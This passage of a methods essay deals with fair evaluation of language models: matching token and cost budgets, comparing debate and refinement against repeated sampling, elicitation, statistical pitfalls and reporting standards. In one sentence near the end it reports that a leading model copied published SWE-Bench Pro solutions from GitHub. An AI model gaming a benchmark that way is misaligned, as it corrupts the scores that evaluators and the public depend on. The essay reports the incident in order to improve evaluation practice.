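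Counting calls to the model is more precise, but calls differ in length. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers the same tokens would buy. With K agents and T rounds, where each agent reads only the previous round, the number is

$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

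Here r is the reply's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls, and in the second round each agent also reads the other four agents' replies. If the prompt and the reply are equally long, r is 0.5 and the debate uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers.

An evaluator who counts tokens must decide whether to include the ones the model reads. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested Best-of-N, a method in which the model writes eight answers, then rereads them all to pick one. When the comparison held the number of written tokens equal, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 7.7 points lower with Best-of-N than with simple repeated sampling. The gap was 9.1 points when the count also included the tokens the model read.

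Two setups with the same token limit can also use different numbers of tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question. Working alone, it produced about 260 visible reasoning tokens on average. When the software divided the question among several copies, they produced about 530 in total.

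Money is often the most practical unit, but it puts expensive models at a disadvantage. Suppose model A needs 3 million tokens for a task at $2 per million, and model B needs 1 million at $10. Only B can finish within a limit of 2 million tokens, but only A can finish within a limit of $8, because the task costs $6 with A and $10 with B. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly under low spending limits because of its price, but could achieve the best results when the limit was high enough.

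Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that an evaluator could try to equalise between methods: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and tool calls. No experiment can match all six, so he recommends choosing which to match before seeing the results. An exact match isn't always necessary. If a simple method does at least as well as a complicated one while using no more of the chosen resources, the complicated one has no advantage. An evaluator can credit the complicated method with a gain only if it beats a simple method that used at least as much of those resources.

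### Multi-turn methods against repeated sampling

Methods in which a model criticises, revises or debates its answers use several times as many tokens as answering once, and extra tokens can raise accuracy by themselves. The usual control is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the software takes the most common answer.

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave several methods a budget of up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency usually beat both debate and Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects on a failed attempt and tries again. The answers in a debate became less varied with each round, which may have led the agents to agree on a wrong one.

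The main exception was Tree of Thoughts, which explores partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. With GPT-4, it clearly did best on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, even at equal budgets. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it did much worse than self-consistency. Mirzaei points out that the study used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals, so many of its smaller differences could be due to chance.

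A 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, separates the effect of collecting several answers from the effect of discussing them. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate between five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate's 4.5-point gain over a single answer therefore came from the extra answers, and the discussion lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

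Mirzaei compared each method with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens. He generated 16 answers per question, calculated the accuracy and token use of votes among 1 to 16 of them, and read off the accuracy at each method's token use. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on 150 school arithmetic problems.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Repeated sampling at the same cost |
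|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 83.3% | 295 | 84.4% |
| Self-Refine (three rounds of criticism and revision) | 83.3% | 1,436 | 88.1% |
| Best-of-N | 84.0% | 2,404 | 88.9% |
| Debate | 86.7% | 2,681 | 89.0% |

Debate scored 3.4 points higher than a single answer but 2.3 points lower than repeated sampling, though the second difference could be due to chance. In 36 such comparisons with repeated sampling, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and two mathematics benchmarks, no method was reliably better and ten results were reliably worse.

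Best-of-N allows an even more controlled test, because the software can also take a vote on the same eight answers. On competition mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model got 52.0% right when it chose an answer itself and 69.3% when the software counted votes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 1.3 points, so models larger than that may judge their own answers even better.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks. Compared with a vote among nine independent answers, debate had no advantage on two of the benchmarks and scored 2.3 points lower on the third.

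Tran and Kiela tested a single model and five multi-agent designs on questions that require linking several facts, with the same limit on reasoning tokens for each. At 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and debate, the best of the five designs, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single model led the best designs by less than half a point. At 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debate led by 8 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single model 41.9%. Dividing the work into steps helped when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones.

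Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's review of nine studies is the largest collection of such comparisons. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer. In 53 of those cases, the system did no better than repeated sampling, or did worse.

Some trained systems are exceptions. *MMDynOpt-Agent* (2026) trained a policy to question a model about images over several steps. In the paper's own comparison, the policy still clearly outperformed self-consistency when both used a similar number of tokens.

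Most of these experiments gave every agent the same information, so discussion could only help the agents use it better. Extra turns can help more when they bring in new information, as when the questioner in MeMo receives facts from another model or a tool-using agent sees each result. The matching control for MeMo would be to repeat the single-turn exchange several times, with the same total tokens, and vote on the answers. Quek and colleagues' comparison of three protocols doesn't include this control.

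### What a failed test leaves open

Evaluators who want to know whether a model could do something dangerous or valuable need to measure its best performance. Trying to get that performance is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, suitable tools, more tokens, several attempts or extra training.

A model's best expected score is at least as high as its expected score under any protocol that someone has tried:

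$$\max_P B(M,P)\ \ge\ B(M,P_0)$$

The tested protocol P₀ therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that solves a task without having seen or guessed the answer can do the task, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens, lost its notes or used a tool incorrectly. Lower bounds also don't establish which of two models is more capable. If one model scores 40% after an afternoon of work on the prompt and another scores 50% after a month, they could be equally capable.

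The token budget is the easiest part of elicitation to study. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran six models on five benchmarks with one shared harness. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits, and added data from two earlier cybersecurity tests. When the history grew too long, the harness replaced old turns with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

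Accuracy kept rising well past the usual token limits on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and Terminal-Bench. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when going from 1 million to 10 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. More tokens also gave models more chances to submit an answer, so the benchmark gains don't come from longer reasoning alone.

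The token budget has an especially large effect on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the strongest models, AISI estimates that the horizon for 80% success on cybersecurity tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens.

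A low token budget can also make progress look slower. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, and AISI's trend line over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing generations of models at the same wide range of budgets.

On other tests, scores stop rising early as the token budget grows. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget gave one model almost no gain on Cybench, a set of security puzzles. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its work, for example by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes agents that missed the decisive clue while investigating a security breach, then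 used their extra budget for more searches.

A flat curve is good evidence that more tokens won't help under that protocol. It doesn't show that the model can do no better, because a time limit, a cap on turns or poor handling of the history can also flatten the curve. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, while the model wrote far fewer tokens.

*Beyond Success Rate* recommends drawing such a curve from completed runs, by checking which would already have succeeded under each lower limit, rather than doing separate runs for each budget. Because every point then comes from the same runs, luck affects them all in the same way. The method may underestimate what a model could do with a small budget, though, since a model told about the lower limit might have worked differently.

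### Choosing the best of many protocols

Choosing the best protocol by its score on the test questions tends to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose 20 protocols all have a true accuracy of 50%. On 300 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 2.9 points. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 55% on average. Testing the protocols on the same questions partly correlates their sampling errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

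Held-out questions, which play no part in the choice, fix this. The evaluator could try all 20 protocols on 150 questions, pick the winner, and run only that one on the other 150. Its expected score on the second set is 50%, the correct value, though the standard error rises from 2.9 points to 4.1. The second set can be used only once. If the evaluator sees a disappointing result, changes the prompt and runs it again, those questions have influenced the choice too.

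For the same reason, each model in a comparison of best setups should get the same number of tries.

Another solution is to choose the configuration in advance. Mirzaei fixed one per method because tuning would have required the correct answers. This removes the selection bias but may understate how well some methods can perform. Vats and Golev similarly drew their 50 tasks before running any model and removed none afterwards.

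The same bias affects anyone who runs many comparisons and reports the striking ones. In Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, one method, a single answer at temperature 0, appeared to beat repeated sampling. It led by 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 11.1), but the lead was no longer significant after a correction for the number of methods tested.

### Comparing two protocols on the same questions

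Suppose a system answers 142 of 300 questions correctly (47.3%) under protocol A and 163 (54.3%) under protocol B, a difference of 21 questions, or 7.0 percentage points. These scores are almost the same as MeMo's on BrowseComp-Plus with 15 unstructured turns and with the structured protocol, respectively.

If A and B had each been tested on a separate random set of 300 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

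$$\sqrt{\frac{0.473\times0.527}{300}+\frac{0.543\times0.457}{300}}\approx0.041$$

The 95% confidence interval is 7.0 ± 8.0 points, or −1.0 to 15.0. It includes zero, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the protocols are equally good.

But both protocols ran on the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard under both. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by comparing the two protocols on each question. The counts inside this table are invented to match the totals.

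| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 118 | 24 | 142 |
| Wrong under A | 45 | 113 | 158 |
| Total | 163 | 137 | 300 |

The 231 questions with the same result under both protocols don't favour either one. The difference comes from the other 69, of which B won 45 and A won 24. Its standard error is now

$$\frac{\sqrt{(24+45)-\frac{(45-24)^2}{300}}}{300}\approx0.027$$

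The interval narrows to 7.0 ± 5.4 points and no longer includes zero. McNemar's test, which treats the 69 questions as coin tosses, supports the same conclusion. If the protocols were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 24 would happen less than 2% of the time.

A reader can't calculate the paired interval from the two totals alone. If A had been right on 60 questions that B got wrong, and B right on 81 that A got wrong, the scores would still be 142 and 163, but the paired interval would run from −0.7 to 14.7. The reader needs the results for each question, or at least those two counts.

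Tran and Kiela publish such counts. When they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, the single model was right and the multi-agent system wrong on 124, and the reverse was true on 72. The single model's lead of 4.4 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, and 1.2 points if they are paired by question.

Even with pairing, a very small test can miss real differences. With 150 paired questions, Mirzaei's standard errors were typically 2.6 points, so he could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or larger. When such a test finds no significant difference, there may still be a real one of several points.

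### Repeated runs and turns that depend on each other

Many publications give a score with its spread over several runs, such as 54.22 ± 0.84 for MeMo's structured protocol. That spread measures how much the score would change if the same questions were run again, but not how much it would change with other questions of the same kind.

With n questions and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

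$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{nR}$$

σ_q² measures how much the chance of success varies between questions, and σ_r² measures how much the result for one question varies between runs. More runs reduce only the term that contains σ_r². In the MeMo example, the standard error with three runs is 0.5 points if it includes only chance between runs, and about 2.8 points if the 300 questions are also treated as a random sample. For the gain from the stages, the standard error between runs was 0.7 points, whereas the invented disagreements above give 2.7 points for a single run of each protocol.

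Mirzaei's intervals account for the choice of questions but not for differences between runs, so he calls them lower bounds on the uncertainty for methods that involve randomness. AISI accounts for both sources of uncertainty in its time horizons by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and the runs from its data.

The formulas also assume that questions are independent, which the turns of one conversation are not. If a model misunderstands the request at the second turn, it may get the next eight wrong for the same reason. With m turns per conversation and a correlation of ρ between their results, N turns contain only as much information as

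$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Fifty conversations of ten turns give 500 marks. At a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 91, and the true standard error is more than twice what a calculation with 500 would give. The remedy is to treat each conversation as one unit, for example by averaging its turns before calculating the standard error.

Questions about the same text are related in a similar way. MeMo's 293 NarrativeQA questions cover only ten books and scripts, so they are weaker evidence of how the system would handle other books than 293 questions about 293 books would be.

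Treating related comparisons as independent can also exaggerate the evidence. Mirzaei found that three methods that make repeated passes over earlier answers did worse than repeated sampling in all 16 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this result would be about 1 in 65,000. But the comparisons came from only six combinations of model and benchmark, and those within a combination shared the same questions. When he counted combinations instead, the probability was about 1 in 64.

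## What to report alongside a score

Readers can account for differences in budget, tuning or luck only if the publication describes the protocol. Each of the ten items below affects the score or what a reader can conclude from it.

- Turn and token limits, with the share of runs that reached them. Otherwise a reader can't tell a model that lacked the ability from one that ran out of budget, as GPT 5.1 did on software repairs.
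- The history that the model receives at each turn, and whether it includes the model's private reasoning. Without this, nobody can judge how much of the task the model had to work out again at every turn, which mattered greatly on ARC-AGI-3.
- The prompts and turn budget of each stage. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the prompts gave away part of the solution.
- Feedback between attempts, and the rule for sending it. Without the rule, nobody can tell how much of the score could come from ruling out rejected answers.
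- The simulated user's model, version and instructions, and how often it made a task impossible. Without these, a reader may blame the agent for the customer's mistakes.
- The stopping rule, and what happens to unfinished runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it marks tasks as incorrect if a model doesn't produce the full output. An evaluator who left those tasks out would report a higher score.
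- Which answer gets the mark. Otherwise a reader can't tell a reliable agent from one that succeeds once in several tries.
- The number of runs and the spread between them. A reader needs both to judge whether a small lead could be luck.
- Cost, and what the token count includes. Vats and Golev cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it scored 52.1% with one harness and 57.8% with another. The lower score took 256.9 million input tokens and the higher one 3.9 million. The two percentages alone would hide that difference.
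- How the evaluator chose the protocol, including how many versions they tried, on which questions and with which models. The best of many protocols tends to score too high on the questions used to pick it.

Any report, even of a single-turn test, should give the exact model version, the provider, the date and the sampling settings. Vats and Golev used their provider's default settings and warn that these can change between runs, so reporting only that the settings were "default" doesn't give readers enough information to repeat an experiment.

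### What the existing standards cover

Two proposals are detailed enough to compare with this list. Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card for agent benchmarks, which sets minimum disclosures in seven areas, including tools, context and scheduling. They warn that leaving out any field makes it hard "to separate model effects from harness effects".

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Each criterion has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. One criterion is that the report describe the actions taken "to surface the full range of model capabilities", known as elicitation.

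| Item | Harness Card | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Turn and token limits | Steps, time and context size | Time or tokens, for full credit |
| History and reasoning | History, summaries and memory; reasoning not named | Only as part of the harness |
| Stage prompts and budgets | No field for prompts | Prompting method, with examples if possible |
| Feedback | Tool errors and self-checks | No separate item |
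| Simulated user | No | No |
| Stopping rule | Yes | No separate item |
| Answer selection | How software reads the output, but not which attempt counts | Sampling method, such as the best of several |
| Number of runs | No | Yes, for full credit |
| Cost | No | No |
| Choice of protocol | No | How the prompts were designed, and results under other conditions |

The Harness Card describes the software well but says little about the experiment, while STREAM does roughly the reverse. Even together, they have no item for the simulated user or the cost. (Zhang and colleagues do publish their own costs, outside the card.)

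A completed card can also omit a setting that matters. Zhang and colleagues' card for their fullest harness lists the limits of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step, but not the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, which may have lowered their scores. That limit appears only in a separate list of model settings.

STREAM rates only the reporting of an evaluation, so a clear description of a questionable protocol can earn full credit. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample texts, an invented developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. It then retries low-scoring questions up to three times. Both steps use the grader's marks to choose an answer, so the result is closer to pass@k than to ordinary accuracy, which readers can tell only because the text describes the selection.

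STREAM also asks developers to report results under other test conditions, or to state that they didn't test any. In the sample table for this criterion, an invented model scores 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five answers. Because the last step changes two things, readers can't tell how much of its 11.1-point gain comes from the larger budget. Such a table is more useful if each row changes only one setting.

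### Official guidance

The US guidance, AI 800-2, is a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on AI 800-2, still linked to the January draft.

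Under the network's guidance, evaluators who refine a protocol as they go should record each version, including "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". For a staged protocol, this record would show whether the turn budgets came from a guess or from twenty trials on the test questions. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves the special problems of agent evaluations to other documents.

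The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the network's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". A result is internally valid if it comes from what the evaluator meant to test and not from a flaw in the setup, and externally valid if it carries over to real-world conditions.

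These three requirements imply most of the ten disclosures. Nobody can reproduce a multi-turn score without the limits, the prompts, the history settings and the stopping rule. If a simulated user took part, the score's external validity depends on how closely the simulated user resembled real users.

### How much publications leave out

Reuel and colleagues, whose audit found basic settings missing from 96.5% of results, also compared developers' records with outside evaluators' records for 180 pairs of model and benchmark on which both had reported results. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

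A missing setting matters less if someone else has repeated the test, but 98.2% of the pairs in the whole collection had results from only one party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

The audit may overstate how much developers leave out. Its data come from evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting that appears only in the appendix of a developer's report could count as missing.

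In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the developers' reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least two researchers assessed most of the evaluations separately, and the companies could object to the findings. None of the reports described elicitation in full. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented benchmark, while the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any benchmark.

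These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. They also predate STREAM, so the audit can't show whether that standard has improved reporting.

One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide progress. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, 59% on a virology test in which the model picks the single correct option. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The o3 report did say that it used the single-answer format, but not how this might affect the comparison. (The two versions also had slightly different questions.)

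The same virology test shows how easily protocols get mixed. Reed and colleagues reported human expert scores alongside Gemini's to make Gemini's results easier to interpret, but on this test the experts had taken the harder version and Gemini the easier one. They disclose this in a note under their chart.

### One result, reported twice

Suppose a benchmark called RepairDesk has 200 cases of broken household appliances. A simulated customer describes the problem, and the model asks questions and then names the faulty part from a list of ten. A typical announcement would give the result in one line: "Model A scores 71% on RepairDesk, ahead of Model B at 66%."

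A full entry could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Model A 71.0% (95% confidence interval 65 to 77); Model B 66.0% under the same protocol; difference 5.0 points (−0.5 to 10.5), paired by case |
| Models | Exact versions, through each developer's API, 3 to 5 March; temperature 1; medium reasoning effort |
| Limits | 12 turns and 40,000 tokens per conversation; Model A reached a limit in 24 of 600 |
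| History and reasoning | Full conversation resent at each turn; private reasoning discarded |
| Stages | Up to 8 turns for questions about symptoms, then up to 4 for checks and diagnosis; prompts attached |
| Feedback | After a wrong first diagnosis, the software says so and allows one more |
| Simulated customer | Model version and prompt attached; reviewers read 100 conversations and found 3 in which its mistakes made the case impossible |
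| Stopping rule | A right diagnosis, a second wrong one, or a limit; no diagnosis counts as wrong |
| Answer selection | Right if either diagnosis is right; Model A's first diagnosis alone scores 58.5% |
| Runs | Three per case; Model A scored 70.0%, 71.5% and 71.5% |
| Cost | Model A $0.31 per conversation, including $0.06 for the customer; 21,000 tokens, counting resent history |
| Choice of protocol | Best of five prompts on 50 practice cases, tried only with Model A; no changes after the test began |
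| Second score | Model A 77.5% with its reasoning kept between turns and nothing else changed |

Most readers of the announcement would conclude that Model A finds the fault 71% of the time. According to the full entry, that is its accuracy when the software tells it that a first diagnosis was wrong and lets it try again. Its first diagnosis is right 58.5% of the time. Picking at random from the other nine parts on the second attempt would raise that to about 63%, so ruling out the first answer explains only part of the improvement.

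The full entry supports a claim about how Model A performs in this setup, but not a firm ranking, although the announcement also implies that Model A is the better model. Both models ran under the same protocol, but the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. The evaluators also chose the prompt by trying it with Model A, which may have favoured that model.

With the full entry, another laboratory could repeat the test for as long as all the models remain available. Neither version shows how many real customers would end up with the right part, because no people took part, or the best score Model A could reach, although the second score shows that it can do better than 71%.

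### Length, secrecy and leaked questions

Reporting these details could make reports long, since the RepairDesk entry takes about 200 words and a report on a new model may cover dozens of benchmarks. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. If several tests share settings, developers can also describe those settings once. Still, companies often write these reports under intense time pressure, and Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

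Reuel and colleagues collect the settings from existing records, including the output of evaluation software. This works for limits, temperatures and run counts, which the software needs to run the test. This method can't recover how many prompts someone tried before the final run, so a person has to write that down. Their format has a field for a link to a plan registered before the test, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

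Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold prompts and harness code than to withhold the number of runs or the rule for choosing an answer, from which a competitor would learn very little. STREAM lets a developer show sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers then know that somebody has checked the method, but they can't look for mistakes themselves.

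Publishing full transcripts carries a different risk, because later models might train on them or find them online. A multi-turn transcript contains the question, the facts the simulated user was holding back and often the right answer. One leading model copied published solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks from GitHub in a similar way. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that avoids such leaks by withholding its test data from models before the evaluation.

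Evaluators can disclose the protocol without publishing the test. Reed and colleagues suggest releasing a single example question, which keeps most of the benefit of a private benchmark. RepairDesk's evaluators could publish every transcript from the 50 practice cases. For the 200 test cases, they could release only a case number and whether each model was right in each run, which would be enough for others to calculate paired comparisons.

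Reporting standards also become outdated as interfaces change. The Harness Card has fields for summaries and persistent memory but none for private reasoning, although some developers' services now keep private reasoning as a standard feature. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard version 1 and expect to update it. Fields will stay useful longer if they describe what happened in the test rather than a product's features. For example, a field for what the model could read at turn 10 will still make sense after developers have replaced compaction with something else.

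### A standard score and an adapted score

Evaluators can publish both a standard score and an adapted one, as ARC Prize now does. They then don't have to choose between a common interface that may hold some models back and adapted setups that make models harder to compare. A large gap between the two scores also shows that the result depends heavily on the harness.

Besides a label, an adapted score needs its own full entry, including who built the adapter, whether they had seen the test, and whether any customer can use it. ARC Prize's leaderboard describes its Provider Adapter only in a phrase, but each developer's service may manage the history differently, so two adapted scores can come from two different protocols.

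The difference between the two scores is easiest to interpret if only one setting changes. In the RepairDesk entry, the only change was retaining the reasoning, so any part of the 6.5-point gain that isn't due to chance comes from that change.

Reporting a second score can double the cost of testing, which is a serious burden for a benchmark as expensive as ARC-AGI-3 but not for every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the final runs at about $216 for all nine of their combinations of model and harness. An evaluator with little money could run the adapted version on a random sample of the tasks and report the wider uncertainty.

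Second scores would also provide data that existing leaderboards lack. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the programming benchmark USACO had 13 models and two harnesses but only 14 combinations, so at most one model had run with both. That is too little overlap to reliably separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

Publishing two scores also lets a company advertise whichever is higher and compare it with a rival's lower one. Benchmark organisers can discourage this by stating in advance which score is for comparing models and which is for judging complete products. A table that mixes the two kinds of score should name the harness beside each score, not in a footnote.
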